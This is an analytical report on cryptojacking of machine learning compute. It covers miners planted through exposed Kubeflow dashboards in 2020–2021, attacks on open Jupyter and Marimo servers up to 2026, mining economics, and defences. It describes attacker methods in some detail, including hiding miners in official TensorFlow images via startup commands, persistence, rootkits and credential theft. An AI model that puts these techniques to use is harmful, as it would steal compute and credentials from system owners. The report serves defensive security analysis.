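# Cryptojacking of machine learning compute: attacks on Kubeflow and exposed Jupyter notebooks

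## Machine learning clusters and the value of stolen computing power

Cryptojacking is the mining of cryptocurrency on other people's computers without their permission. The attacker keeps the coins, while the owner pays for the hardware and electricity. Many victims run databases, web servers or badly configured cloud accounts that have nothing to do with AI. In 2020, security companies also began to report miners in systems built to train and run machine learning models. Those systems often contain graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and can also mine some cryptocurrencies.

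The usual explanation for these attacks is that attackers want the GPUs. Whether that is right depends on how outside code gets onto these systems and which coins a GPU can mine profitably.

### How a machine learning team shares its computers

Teams that train models usually share a pool of machines and run each job in a container, an isolated running program with its own libraries and settings. A researcher can therefore prepare a job on a laptop and run it unchanged on a rented server. Each container starts from an image, a packaged file that anyone can build and that many people publish in open collections such as Docker Hub.

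Kubernetes is open-source software that runs containers on a group of machines called a cluster. A user sends the cluster a request that names an image and the processors, memory and GPUs it needs. Kubernetes then chooses a machine with enough room and starts the container there, in a unit called a pod. Programs inside the cluster can send such requests too. Each program acts under a service account, an identity with its own permissions, and a program with broad permissions can start containers throughout the cluster.

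Kubeflow is an open-source toolkit for machine learning on Kubernetes, controlled through a web dashboard. One component, Kubeflow Pipelines, builds a job out of steps such as preparing data and training a model. Each step is a separate container with its own image (Chierici, 2021, *Detecting new crypto-mining attack targeting Kubeflow and TensorFlow*), so anyone who can create a pipeline can choose an image and have the cluster run it.

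A Jupyter server is simpler. It is a web service that lets a user run code on the machine hosting it. The user types code into a notebook page in the browser, and the server runs it and returns the result. Many installations also offer a terminal, which gives the user a command line on the host. The user can work from a cheap laptop while the code runs on a machine with a GPU.

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python and AI jobs over many machines. A head node receives each job, assigns its tasks to worker machines and tracks the results. Teams use Ray to train a model on many GPUs or to serve a trained model to many users. It can run with or without Kubernetes.

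### Why an intruder needs no software flaw

Kubeflow, Jupyter and Ray exist to run whatever code users submit. If one of them is reachable from the public internet without a login, a stranger can run code on it just as an employee would. To mine on an online shop's server, by contrast, an attacker must first steal a password or find a bug that makes the server run the attacker's code.

Lang (2022), a researcher at the security company Sysdig, made the same observation about Docker, a program that runs containers on a single machine. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* calls an attack on an exposed Docker control interface "a no-exploit way to run arbitrary code on someone else's system". An early Kubernetes case followed this pattern. In 2018, someone found a Tesla administrative console that had no password and used it to install a miner, according to Sophos' *Microsoft Azure users leave front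 door open for cryptomining crooks*.

Software updates do little against this because there is no bug to fix. The remedy is to keep the service off the public internet or require a proper login. Detection is also harder because the intruder's miner runs among many other heavy jobs.

### How mining pays

A cryptocurrency keeps its record of payments in blocks, and the computers in its network must agree on who adds the next one. Under proof of work, the first participant, or miner, to solve a puzzle adds the block and receives new coins. *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (Trail of Bits, 2019) describes the standard version, in which the miner puts the block's data and a changeable number through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a random-looking string of bits. The miner keeps changing the number and trying again until the string begins with enough zeros to win. Each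 extra zero doubles the expected number of attempts, but anyone can check a winning answer with a single calculation.

A lone server would almost never win, so miners join pools. A pool gives its members an easier version of the puzzle, counts the solutions each sends in, and divides its winnings in proportion. Pools suit attackers because a hijacked machine needs only an outgoing connection. XMRig, an open-source program that mostly mines the currency Monero, typically reads the pool, the coin and the wallet to pay from one configuration file. Lang found that TeamTNT, a cryptojacking operation that is probably one person, later placed a relay between its victims and the pool. The infected machines then held no wallet address and contacted no known pool, which makes TeamTNT's earnings hard to measure.

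Suprnova's *Mining Profitability*, a mining pool's guide, gives the formula for a miner's daily revenue:

(own speed ÷ speed of the whole network) × blocks per day × coins per block × price per coin

An honest miner then subtracts costs, and Suprnova puts electricity alone at 70 to 90 percent of operating expenses. A hijacker pays for neither electricity nor hardware. In *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) reports mining a new coin, Pearl, for about eight hours on rented consumer GPUs. The rent was about $5.70, and the pool paid out 1.2477 coins, worth roughly 95 cents at the price of $0.76 that Basu cites. Basu therefore lost about $4.75, while someone who had hijacked the same GPUs would have gained about 95 cents. Attackers have to find machines and write scripts, but once a script works, each further victim takes almost no extra effort.

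### Processors and GPUs mine different coins

The best hardware for mining depends on the coin, because each coin sets its own puzzle. Monero switched to the RandomX algorithm on 30 November 2019, according to reaster.dev's *A proof of work where the work is the CPU itself*. For every attempt, RandomX generates a new random program and runs it against about two gigabytes of data. These programs branch often and access memory irregularly, which ordinary processors are built to handle. GPUs get their speed from doing the same operation on many pieces of data at once, so they lose most of their advantage here. CoinCalculators' *RandomX Algorithm* puts an RTX 4090, a top consumer GPU of 2022, at about 5,500 attempts a second, and a Ryzen 9 5950X desktop processor at about 22,000.

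GPUs are no longer well suited to mining Monero, though they were under its previous algorithm, CryptoNight. *Cryptonight Gpu Mining Efficiency*, a thesis from those years, treats them as the best way to mine the coin. The claim that GPUs suit Monero is still common, and Sophos listed it among the coins for which they are "great" even after the switch to RandomX. The designers of RandomX chose CPUs because they are so widespread, which would let more people take part. As a side effect, nearly any server an attacker breaks into can mine Monero. An attacker who runs a Monero miner on a GPU server mostly uses its CPUs, while the expensive GPUs sit idle.

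Ethereum was the largest single source of GPU-mining revenue when it replaced mining with proof of stake in September 2022, according to MiningBoard's *GPU Mining vs AI Rental* (November 2026). Under proof of stake, people who lock up coins as a deposit add the blocks. The coins that GPUs can still mine earn little. Kryptex's *NVIDIA H100 80Gb HBM3 GPU* lists six for the H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia released in 2022: Quai, Ravencoin, Conflux, Neurai, Ergo and EthereumPoW. In the year to January 2026, the best of the coins on offer earned an H100 an average of about $2 a day after electricity, according to Kryptex's *NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3*. An undated reading on MiningBoard's *Nvidia H100 PCIe* gives lower figures of $0.70 to $1.52 a day before electricity from KawPow, the algorithm behind Ravencoin and Neurai, and $0.24 from Ethash, Ethereum's old algorithm.

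Pearl changed this in the spring of 2026. Its miners multiply large matrices, the operation that dominates AI training, using a scheme that Komargodski and Weinstein (2026) set out in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*. The network opened on 27 April, and Philpot (2026), in *Pearl (PRL)*, describes a rush of people renting cloud GPUs just to mine. The rush faded quickly as more miners joined and returns fell. One tracker's estimate of the daily return from an RTX 5090, a newer consumer card, fell from $33.80 to $17.19 within weeks.

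Mining Pearl still earns far more than mining the older coins. In November 2026, MiningBoard listed mining earnings of $12.66 a day for an H100 NVL, one version of the chip. This is apparently net of electricity, since the same page's rate for Pearl was $0.0195 a day per unit of speed, or $13.65 a day for the 700 units listed in MiningBoard's *Nvidia H100 NVL*. That second page shows only $6.82 a day for the same card, at a different, undated time, so any estimate of earnings from Pearl is reliable only for about as long as the coin's price holds.

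### What a stolen GPU node earns and costs

An attacker who takes over one server with eight H100s and mines on all of them for 30 days before anyone notices would use 5,760 GPU-hours (8 × 24 × 30), or 240 GPU-days.

The victim's loss has no single price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual transactions at specialist GPU clouds stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October 2026. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, charged $47.757 an hour for a prepaid eight-GPU server, or $5.97 per GPU. The attacker earns about $3,276 from 240 days of mining Pearl at the November rate, or $365 from mining KawPow for the same period at the higher of MiningBoard's two readings, both before electricity costs.

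| Rental price per GPU-hour | Victim's cost | Loss per $1 mined, Pearl | Loss per $1 mined, KawPow |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (transactions) | $15,782 | $4.80 | $43 |
| $5.97 (AWS) | $34,387 | $10.50 | $94 |

These costs are the market value of the stolen hours, and a victim may lose less or more. A company that is already renting the server gets no extra bill but loses the use of the GPUs, which is a small loss if they would have been idle. In a busy period, the loss may exceed the market price because the company cannot always rent replacement GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes on-demand capacity as sold out across all GPU types.

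During the rush, the miner's income was closer to the victim's loss. Basu's table lists an H100 as earning 2.15 Pearl coins an hour, about $1.63, when the lowest rental price was $1.50. That yield is probably too high. Basu assumed 800 blocks a day, but the 194-second block interval in MiningBoard's *Pearl Mining Hardware* allows only about 445, which would reduce the income to about 91 cents an hour. Even then, at the lowest rental price, the victim lost less than two dollars for each dollar mined.

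Security writers usually quote a much higher figure. Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) put the victims' bill at $430,000 for $8,100 of mined coins, or $53 for every dollar. The $430,000 is an estimate from a company that sells cloud security, not a total of real invoices. Lang explains that Sysdig traced about 40 Monero coins to TeamTNT's wallets and tested how much it cost to mine one coin on rented AWS servers, finding a median of roughly $11,000.

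The ratio therefore describes processor mining at the Monero price of April 2022, around $200. The ticker on InsideBitcoins' *Pearl Price, Chart & Market Cap* listed Monero at $608.68 on 23 October 2026. If mining a coin still took exactly $11,000 of server time, which is unlikely, the loss per dollar would now be about $18. The figure of 53 is of little use for estimating losses on a GPU server, since the table puts it within the range for KawPow but far above the range for Pearl.

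The absolute sums matter more to an attacker than the ratio. Three of these eight-GPU servers would earn about $9,800 from a month of mining Pearl. That is more than the total Sysdig could trace to TeamTNT, although Lang thinks TeamTNT's true total was higher.

### Two explanations for the attacks

One view is that attackers choose machine learning systems for their hardware. Chierici, also at Sysdig, argued in 2021 that Kubeflow clusters are "perfect targets" because machine learning and mining both need a lot of computing power and often GPUs. Microsoft had already made the same point about the clusters' GPU nodes. If so, attackers would look for machine learning services in particular, check for GPUs once inside, and install a program that mines a GPU coin.

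The other view is that attackers take whatever is exposed. TeamTNT fits this view well. It began with Redis, a data store, then moved on to Docker and later Kubernetes, and Lang saw no sign that it chose its victims carefully. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, uses the phrase "targets of opportunity with scripted attacks" in its summary of Sysdig's findings. Lang says such attackers mine Monero because most cloud machines have no GPU, so a GPU miner would be useless on them even though it could earn more. If this view is right, attackers will treat a Jupyter server like any other exposed machine and run the same CPU miner on it as on a hijacked database.

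An attack on a machine learning system does not by itself show that the attacker was seeking GPUs, because these systems have many GPUs but are also unusually easy for outsiders to run code on. What the attacker did after getting in is better evidence. The motives could also be mixed, as when a script breaks into any system it can reach and adds a GPU miner only where it finds a GPU.

The date of an attack can also help show whether the attacker wanted GPUs. GPU mining paid well until September 2022, poorly for the next three and a half years, and better again from the spring of 2026. Attackers who wanted GPUs for mining should have lost interest in the middle period, but Monero miners had no reason to. According to MiningBoard's November figures, an H100 NVL earns $50.98 a day when rented out for AI work, four times its income from mining, so an attacker who valued the hardware might prefer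 to sell its computing power.

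## 2020 to 2021: attacks through exposed Kubeflow dashboards

Attackers were mining through open Kubernetes control panels before anyone reported an attack on Kubeflow. Fortune (2018) reported that researchers at the security company RedLock discovered the 2018 attack on Tesla when they came across its open Kubernetes console and found someone already mining there. One pod also contained access keys to Amazon storage where Tesla kept telemetry, according to PortSwigger's *Hackers infiltrated electric car giant’s cloud environment*. Naked Security, a news site run by Sophos, reported that RedLock had found hundreds of similar consoles, including some at the insurer Aviva and the SIM card maker Gemalto.

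Microsoft's *Detect large-scale cryptocurrency mining attack against Kubernetes clusters* (2020), published on 8 April, describes a miner that appeared on tens of clusters within two hours. Microsoft saw the attack through Azure Security Center, which monitors customers' clusters. The attacker configured each cluster to run ten copies of an XMRig container and listed the clusters' secrets, which can include passwords for other systems. The attacker did both through the service account of the Kubernetes dashboard, a web page for managing a cluster. The attacker could have found the dashboard open on the internet, reached it from a container inside the cluster, or logged in with valid credentials. Microsoft chose the first explanation because its service had raised alerts about exposed dashboards on some of the clusters.

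### One image on many clusters

In the same month, Microsoft's researchers noticed a different suspect image on many clusters. *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk*, published in June 2020, traces it to a public repository with a name of random letters. The image contained XMRig. The repository held several more images with other mining settings, some of which had also appeared on clusters.

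The researchers could not tell from the image how it had got onto the clusters, so they looked for something the affected clusters had in common. Most ran Kubeflow, and Microsoft inferred that the attacker had come in through it. This is reasonable, since Kubeflow is a specialist tool and would be rare in a random group of clusters, but the evidence is indirect. Microsoft does not say what share of all the clusters it monitors run Kubeflow, and the attacker probably got into the affected clusters without Kubeflow another way, perhaps through an open Kubernetes dashboard.

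A more specific clue was a namespace called "anonymous", which Microsoft saw in many of the attacked clusters. Namespaces are the separate areas into which Kubeflow divides a cluster, and Kubeflow suggests this name when it asks a first-time visitor to create one. An intruder who clicked through the welcome page would have created the namespace, but a legitimate owner could have done the same.

Microsoft put the number of affected clusters in the "tens", but some coverage reported thousands, including Security Magazine's *Microsoft: Misconfigured Kubeflow Workloads are a Cybersecurity Risk*, which credits the news site Threatpost. The mistake may come from the opening of Microsoft's post, where the company says it monitors thousands of clusters. The true total could be higher than tens, because Microsoft counted only clusters that its own service could see. Other cloud companies also warned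 their customers, including Huawei, which published *Misconfigured Kubeflow Causes Unauthorized Access Vulnerability* on 15 June 2020.

### How the dashboard became public

Kubeflow was working as designed, although Huawei called the problem a vulnerability. Web traffic reaches the Kubeflow dashboard through a gateway that runs on Istio, a networking program. By default, that gateway had no public address, so users had to open the dashboard through port-forwarding, which creates a tunnel from their own computer through the Kubernetes control interface.

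The tunnel also restricted access to the dashboard, because Kubernetes opens one only for users with valid cluster credentials. The dashboard itself often had no login. Kubeflow's documentation for version 0.7 describes a login system as optional and includes instructions for users without one to port-forward straight to the gateway.

Some users changed the gateway's setting to "load balancer", which gives a service a public address. Microsoft believes they did this for the convenience of opening the dashboard directly in a browser. If the installation had no login of its own, this change removed the only restriction on who could use the dashboard.

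### From the dashboard to a running miner

Microsoft demonstrated two ways to start a miner from an open dashboard. One uses the form for creating a Jupyter notebook server, which accepts a custom image. Kubeflow does not check that the image contains a notebook, so an attacker can enter the address of a mining image and Kubeflow will start it.

The other way is for the attacker to open a new or existing notebook and run a short Python program that sends Kubernetes a request to start another container. The request succeeds because the notebook runs under a service account that, by default, can create containers in its namespace.

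These demonstrations show what an attacker could have done, not what Microsoft logged on each cluster. The post's closing summary states that the attacker used the service account, but the post includes no records from a victim to support this. A year later, Yossi Weizman of Microsoft described the same post as showing how attackers "might" use the dashboard. Which method the attacker used matters to defenders because removing the notebook's permission to create containers would block the Python program but not a custom image, since Kubeflow itself starts that container.

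Microsoft attributed the attacker's interest in Kubeflow to the hardware. It wrote that machines used for machine learning are "often relatively powerful, and in some cases include GPUs", which makes these clusters "a perfect target". XMRig mostly mines Monero, so it would have used the powerful processors but left any GPUs largely idle. The campaign against ordinary Kubernetes dashboards also used XMRig, and nothing Microsoft reported in 2020 suggests that the attacker looked for GPUs.

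### The campaign of May 2021

The next campaign did involve GPUs. In late May 2021, Microsoft saw a sudden rise in pods running TensorFlow, a machine learning library, on a number of clusters. Weizman (2021), in *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow*, reports that the pods were mining cryptocurrency and that the attackers had again come in through exposed Kubeflow dashboards. They were still breaking into new clusters when the post appeared on 8 June. Weizman calls the campaign large-scale but doesn't give the number of victims.

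The pods appeared on the clusters at the same time. Weizman concludes that the attackers had scanned the internet, kept a list of open dashboards and then attacked them together. If they had broken into each cluster as they found it, the pods would have appeared more gradually.

This time the attackers used the dashboard to create a new pipeline in Kubeflow Pipelines, and chose the image and startup command for its steps. One container collected information about the cluster's processors and GPUs in preparation for mining. At least two more containers mined on each cluster, one running XMRig on the processors and another running Ethminer, an open-source program that mines Ethereum on GPUs. Mining Ethereum this way still paid well in 2021.

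The attackers started all of these containers from two images in TensorFlow's official Docker Hub account, a standard one and one with GPU support. The GPU image includes the software needed to run calculations on Nvidia cards, so it was a convenient base for a GPU miner as well as a disguise.

### Why a genuine image hides a miner

A container image has a default program that runs at startup, but whoever requests the container can replace it with another command. The attackers left the TensorFlow image unchanged and put their own instructions in the startup command. The mining software came from GitHub, a code-sharing site.

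Many companies allow only images from approved sources on their clusters. This rule would have blocked the random-letter repository of 2020 but not the 2021 pods, because a machine learning team would likely approve TensorFlow. Checking the image's digital fingerprint would not have helped either, because it was identical to the official one. A scan of the image would have found only TensorFlow.

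Cimpanu (2021) obscured this point in the news article *Microsoft: ML infrastructure under attack from cryptomining gangs again*, writing that the pipelines ran a version of TensorFlow modified to mine. A fingerprint check would have caught a modified image, but catching what Weizman describes requires checking the startup command or the programs running inside the container.

### How the two campaigns compare

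| | April 2020 | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Exposed Kubeflow dashboard, inferred from what the clusters had in common | Exposed Kubeflow dashboard |
| How the miner started | Uncertain: a custom notebook image or code in a notebook | A malicious pipeline |
| Disguise | None: the miner was inside an image from an unknown repository | Genuine TensorFlow images, with the miner added separately |
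| Hardware used | Processors (XMRig) | Processors (XMRig) and GPUs (Ethminer) |

Cimpanu presents the 2021 attacks as an apparent continuation of the earlier campaign, which had died down after Microsoft's warning. Weizman calls them a new campaign and points out how they differed from the earlier one. Microsoft's evidence does not show whether the same people had improved their methods or others had read Microsoft's first post, which explained how to get from an open dashboard to a running container.

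The 2021 campaign is much stronger evidence than the 2020 one that attackers wanted GPUs. They checked what hardware was available, picked an image with GPU support and installed a GPU miner. They also ran a CPU miner on every cluster, so they didn't want only GPUs. Weizman does not say how many of the clusters had a GPU, or whether the hardware check changed what the attackers ran. If they started both miners everywhere, the GPU miner's pod would have failed on clusters without GPUs, but the CPU miner would still have earned them some Monero.

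The attackers evidently searched for Kubeflow in particular, which is consistent with wanting machine learning hardware. But an open Kubeflow dashboard also lets a stranger start containers in a few clicks, which would attract miners even if the machines behind it were ordinary.

### Microsoft's advice and its limits

In both years, Microsoft's main advice was to keep the dashboard off the internet or put a proper login in front of it, which would have stopped both campaigns at the first step. *Exposed sensitive interfaces*, part of Microsoft's catalogue of attacks on Kubernetes, gives the same advice for several other tools that attackers have exploited, including Argo Workflows and Apache NiFi. These tools require no login by default because their developers did not intend them to face the internet. According to the catalogue, an attacker who has taken over one container can also use such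 tools from inside the cluster, so a private address is only a partial defence.

In its 2020 post, Microsoft told owners to check whether their gateway was a public load balancer. This check finds the mistake Microsoft had seen, but owners can expose a gateway in other ways. Kubeflow's installation guide also warns against the "NodePort" setting, which opens a port on every machine in the cluster.

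The rest of the advice was about finding or blocking the miner:

- **Searching for the known image.** This finds images from the 2020 repository, but it would miss the same files in a repository with another name.
- **Allowing only trusted images.** Microsoft recommended this in 2020, and the attackers of 2021 got around it by using TensorFlow.
- **Inspecting startup commands.** Weizman told owners to list every pod that runs TensorFlow and read its command. This would expose the 2021 miners, but on a busy cluster someone has to know which commands are normal.
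- **Watching what containers do while they run.** This does not depend on names or images. On a machine learning cluster, however, a miner is hard to tell from other heavy jobs. Chierici mentions slower systems and higher bills as signs of an attack, and a large training job can cause both.

Microsoft's April 2020 post also recommended giving service accounts only the permissions they need. That is easy for a dashboard that staff use only to view a cluster, but Kubeflow needs permission to create containers to work. An owner can limit where Kubeflow creates them and how much computing power they get, but cannot remove the permission.

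Neither Kubeflow post mentions outgoing traffic. A miner normally has to contact a pool or a relay, and the 2021 attackers apparently also had to fetch their programs from GitHub. Limiting the clusters' outgoing connections to an approved list of addresses would have made both campaigns much less useful to the attackers, although it would inconvenience researchers who constantly download data and code.

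### Kubeflow's login today

Since 2020, Kubeflow has made a login part of its standard installation. In version 1.1, the login was a separate configuration, with a default password printed in the instructions. Release 26.03.1 of the community edition, from 2026, includes Dex, which checks who a user is, and oauth2-proxy, which blocks visitors who have not logged in, according to Kubeflow's release announcement.

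Giving the gateway a public address, the shortcut of 2020, is also less convenient now. Port-forwarding is still the default way to access Kubeflow, and several of its web applications do not work over an unencrypted connection from another computer. Parts of the dashboard will therefore be broken for users who take the shortcut until they set up encryption. They can turn off the encryption requirement, but the installation guide advises against it.

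The weak point is the default password. In July 2026, Kubeflow's *Access the Dashboard* still listed the same username and password for every new community installation. The installation guide warns owners to change the password before using Kubeflow for real work, and preferably to connect their company's own login system. Microsoft's *Authenticate Kubeflow users with Custom Password or Entra Id* explains how to do either on Azure. Owners can ignore this advice, and an exposed dashboard that still uses the published password is hardly safer than one without a login.

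Some installations do not include the login. According to Kubeflow's guide in 2024, teams can install Kubeflow Pipelines by itself, and this standalone version neither depends on the login service nor keeps users apart. The 2021 attackers used the Pipelines component.

### Flaws in the login and in Pipelines

Two auditors from Ada Logics reviewed six Kubeflow projects in August and September 2025. *Kubeflow Security Audit* (Korczynski and Korczynski, 2025) reports 14 security issues, three of them critical. Two of the critical issues are in the systems Kubeflow uses to test its own code. The third affects Notebooks and Katib, a tool for tuning a model's training settings. Both services are supposed to check that a request comes from a logged-in user, but they check only that it contains a username. Anyone who can send requests directly to these services could bypass the login by entering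 someone else's username.

The auditors found this flaw late and didn't have time to assess it, so they warned that its severity rating could change considerably. In a standard installation, the gateway checks the login before passing on a request, so the flaw should matter mostly when an attacker can bypass the gateway, for example from a hijacked container in the same cluster. The auditors also found that parts of Kubeflow lacked network policies, the rules that limit which programs in a cluster can connect to each other. Release 26.03 fixed the policies for several supporting components, including the gateway and the login services.

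Two more flaws became public in 2026. Insinuator's *CVE-2026-47237* (2026) describes how a logged-in user with ordinary editing rights could steal other users' access tokens and take over their accounts. The finders say versions before 1.10 are vulnerable, while the official entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47237* (2026), lists every version before the first 26.03 test release. Anyone running version 1.10 would be wise to assume it is affected.

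The more serious flaw can be exploited without logging in. OSV's *CVE-2026-54745* (2026), published in August, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Anyone who can reach the web interface of Kubeflow Pipelines can make its server send requests for them, even when access checks are on. The server may be able to reach internal services that the attacker can't. Version 2.17.0 of Pipelines fixes the flaw, but Kubeflow 26.03.1 came with version 2.16.1, so its users have to update Pipelines separately or move to a later Kubeflow release.

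These are bugs that software updates fix, unlike the open dashboards of 2020 and 2021, but the updates may not reach everyone in time. The community supports each release for only about six months, on a best-effort basis. It also plans to end support for the first version of Notebooks at the end of 2026, and release 26.03.1 included the replacement only as a test version.

### How much is still exposed

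The internet-scanning company Censys found more than 294,000 public addresses running one of 43 AI tools in 2026, up from about 183,000 in October 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*. *InferD* (2026), a paper about honeypots for AI systems, cites a survey of 320,102 public language model services in which missing logins were widespread. The paper attributes this to developers who assume their tools will run on a trusted network and leave the owner to provide one. Kubeflow's developers made the same assumption in 2020.

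These totals do not show how many Kubeflow dashboards are open. The number of addresses is also a poor measure of the risk, because some of the tools control a single machine, while one Kubeflow dashboard can start containers across a whole cluster.

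## 2022 to 2026: attacks through exposed Jupyter notebooks

An open Jupyter server usually gives an intruder one machine instead of a cluster, except inside Kubeflow, where a notebook can start further containers. The server is easier to abuse than a Kubeflow dashboard because the intruder needs only Jupyter's terminal, not an image or pipeline. Commands in that terminal run with the same rights as Jupyter, so if the owner started Jupyter as root, the Linux administrator account, the intruder controls the whole machine.

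Removing the terminal would not help much, because a line of Python in a notebook can start any other program. Project Jupyter's documentation, *Security in the Jupyter Server*, treats access to either the terminal or the process that runs notebook code as equivalent to every other permission.

### The access token and why users turn it off

By default, Jupyter accepts connections only from the machine it runs on and requires an access token. Project Jupyter introduced the token in version 4.3 of the notebook software, according to its *Security in the Jupyter notebook server*. Each time the server starts, it generates a long random token and prints a web link containing it in the terminal. Anyone who opens the server in a browser must supply the token, so a stranger who finds the server sees only a login form. The token is practically impossible to guess, but a user who posts the link publicly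 gives others access.

A user working on a remote server has to let it accept outside connections, and then fetch a new token after every restart. The token can also break other software. Necromuralist (2016), in *How Do You Disable Authentication*, asked Jupyter's mailing list how to turn the token off because it had stopped a notebook add-on for the Emacs text editor from working, and had gone back to an older version of Jupyter in the meantime.

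Setting both the token and the password to empty text removes the login. Project Jupyter marks this as "NOT RECOMMENDED" unless something else restricts access. A notebook protected only by a firewall becomes public as soon as someone loosens the firewall's rules. Setting a password turns the token off by default, so a user who picks a weak password is less protected than one who changes nothing.

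### How many servers are open

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) published the newest count in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, the survey of AI services that the *InferD* paper cites. Using FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, they found 24,531 reachable Jupyter servers on 20 April 2025. Most of these probably required a login, since only 53 of the 379 that the researchers tested (14 percent) answered requests without one. For Ollama, a program for running language models, the share was about 80 percent.

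If the sample is representative, about 3,400 of the reachable servers, give or take 900, would respond to unauthenticated requests. Fewer would let an unauthenticated user run code, because a server can reveal something harmless, such as its version number, and still require a token for everything else.

Aqua Security's *Real-world Cyber Attacks Targeting Data Science Tools*, an older survey from around 2022, found about 10,000 reachable notebooks, of which 70 gave full control to anyone with a browser. That 0.7 percent and the newer survey's 14 percent are not a reliable measure of how much more careless owners became, because Aqua counted only servers that it could fully control. Some open servers are also other researchers' honeypots.

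### From TeamTNT to Qubitstrike

Aqua, which sells security software for containers, also ran Jupyter honeypots, and most of the attackers who got in started a miner. One of them was TeamTNT, which had added Jupyter to its targets. Others opened the terminal, downloaded XMRig and a configuration file, and started the miner.

*Qubitstrike* (Bill, 2023) describes a more elaborate attack on a honeypot run by Cado Security, now part of Darktrace. Someone connected from an IP address in Tunisia and opened Jupyter's terminal. The commands were spread over 195 seconds, so a person was probably typing them. The attacker first displayed details of the processor, then tried to become root, looked through the files and checked for a download tool. The last command fetched a script from Codeberg, a code-sharing site, ran it, deleted it and cleared the command history.

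The script first renamed the machine's download tools, probably to avoid security software that watches for them. It used long lists of program names and network addresses to stop rival miners, and it wiped several system logs. Then it installed XMRig under a name that looks like a Python tool's and let it use up to 90 percent of the processor.

To stay on the machine, the script scheduled tasks that restarted the miner after a reboot, downloaded the script again every day and checked for rival miners every minute. It also added the attacker's own key for SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote Linux machine. A rootkit called Diamorphine, which alters the core of the operating system, hid the miner from the list of running programs. Finally, the script looked up which other machines the root account had connected to over SSH and tried to install itself on each.

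The script also searched the disk for credentials to AWS, Google Cloud and other services, and sent them to a Telegram chat. Cado had planted an AWS key that raises an alarm when someone uses it. Soon after the theft, someone tried to look up the role attached to the key, then stopped, probably because they realised it was a trap. A working key might have been worth far more than the honeypot's processor, because it could have let the attacker start new servers at the owner's expense.

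Nothing in Bill's account shows the attacker using a GPU or looking for one. The script's status message to its operator included the number of processors but had no entry for GPUs. The only trace of GPU mining is lolMiner, a GPU mining program, which appears in the script's list of rival programs to stop. Other attackers may have run lolMiner on similar machines, but people who write such scripts often copy from each other, so the entry may have come from an attack on a different kind of target.

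### Two campaigns reported in March 2025

Cado Security's *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* describes another attack on one of its honeypots. The attacker first tried to run a Windows installer, which loaded a program disguised as Java. If that failed, the attacker's commands fetched a Linux script. On either system, a small loader then downloaded the miner from GitHub or a similar site in encrypted form, which made it harder for scanners to recognise. The Linux script also installed a second, unencrypted copy of the same miner, and Cado could not explain why.

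The miner supported nine currencies, including Ravencoin, which is mined on GPUs. The nine appear to match the coins built into XMRig, so the attacker may simply have kept that program's list. Ravencoin's inclusion is therefore weak evidence that the attacker wanted GPUs. The wallet address Cado published has the format of a Monero address, and Cado mentions no GPU use.

On one of the servers used in the attack, Cado Security also found a version of the attack made for websites that run on PHP, a common web programming language. It installed the same programs. Cado points to similar earlier attacks on Ivanti's remote-access product and on unpatched Korean web servers, but does not establish that the same people were responsible. This would fit an attacker who kept looking for new ways to deliver the same miner.

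Aqua Security's *Stopping Sobolan Malware with Aqua Runtime Protection* describes the other campaign. In January 2025, an attacker entered through a JupyterLab server with no login, then unpacked an archive of 13 files, including several miners. One script changed the terminal's settings so that opening it required a password the attacker had chosen. The main miner's traffic looked like a database connection, although the program had no database functions.

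Another script checked the machine every 15 seconds and stopped any program using more than three processor cores, except the main miner. It would apparently have stopped the attacker's other miners too if they exceeded that limit. On a machine used for machine learning, it could also stop the owner's jobs, which would quickly draw attention to the attack. Aqua Security reports nothing that suggests GPU mining, and the fact that the script monitored processor use suggests that the attacker was mining on the CPU.

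### Ransomware, floods and football

Intruders have also used open notebooks for purposes other than mining. In 2022, someone entered an Aqua Security honeypot, pasted in a Python program that encrypts every file in a chosen folder, and ran it. Jiang, Pressato and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem*, write that the attacker demanded a ransom, but Aqua's original account, *Threat Alert*, says there was no ransom note. Aqua suspected that the attacker was experimenting or that the honeypot had shut down too early. The intruder had first downloaded a small test file that Aqua knew from many mining attacks on Jupyter, so a miner may have been trying out ransomware. In August 2024, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing “Panamorfi” Distributed Denial-of-Service (DDoS) Campaign Targeting Misconfigured Jupyter Notebooks* (2024) warned of attackers who used notebooks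 to flood other servers with connection requests. Three months later, Paganini (2024), in *Unsecured JupyterLab and Jupyter Notebooks servers abused for illegal streaming*, reported that intruders on Aqua's honeypots had copied live broadcasts from the sports network beIN to an illegal stream. These attacks don't need a GPU, since flooding and streaming depend on a good internet connection and ransomware depends on files that the owner will pay to recover.

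### Marimo: a flaw in the login itself

The attackers in these cases mostly relied on owners who had left their notebooks open. Notebook software also has bugs, and Jiang and colleagues found that the number of security reports mentioning Jupyter notebooks doubled between 2023 and 2024. In April 2026, attackers began to exploit a bug in Marimo, a newer alternative to Jupyter. Marimo checked the login on its other connections but not on its terminal, so anyone who could reach the server could open a terminal, even if the owner had set up a login. The flaw, CVE-2026-39987, affects versions up to 0.20.4, and version 0.23.0 fixes it.

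The first attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the developers published the flaw, according to Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026). The intruder entered a Sysdig honeypot and spent less than three minutes reading planted cloud keys and searching for SSH keys. The intruder returned about an hour later to read the cloud keys again, but didn't install a miner. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Sysdig recorded 662 attempts to exploit the flaw between 11 and 14 April, from only 11 addresses. Some of those intruders searched databases and tried to reach other machines. One installed NKAbuse, a program for controlling a computer remotely, from a page on Hugging Face, where developers share AI models.

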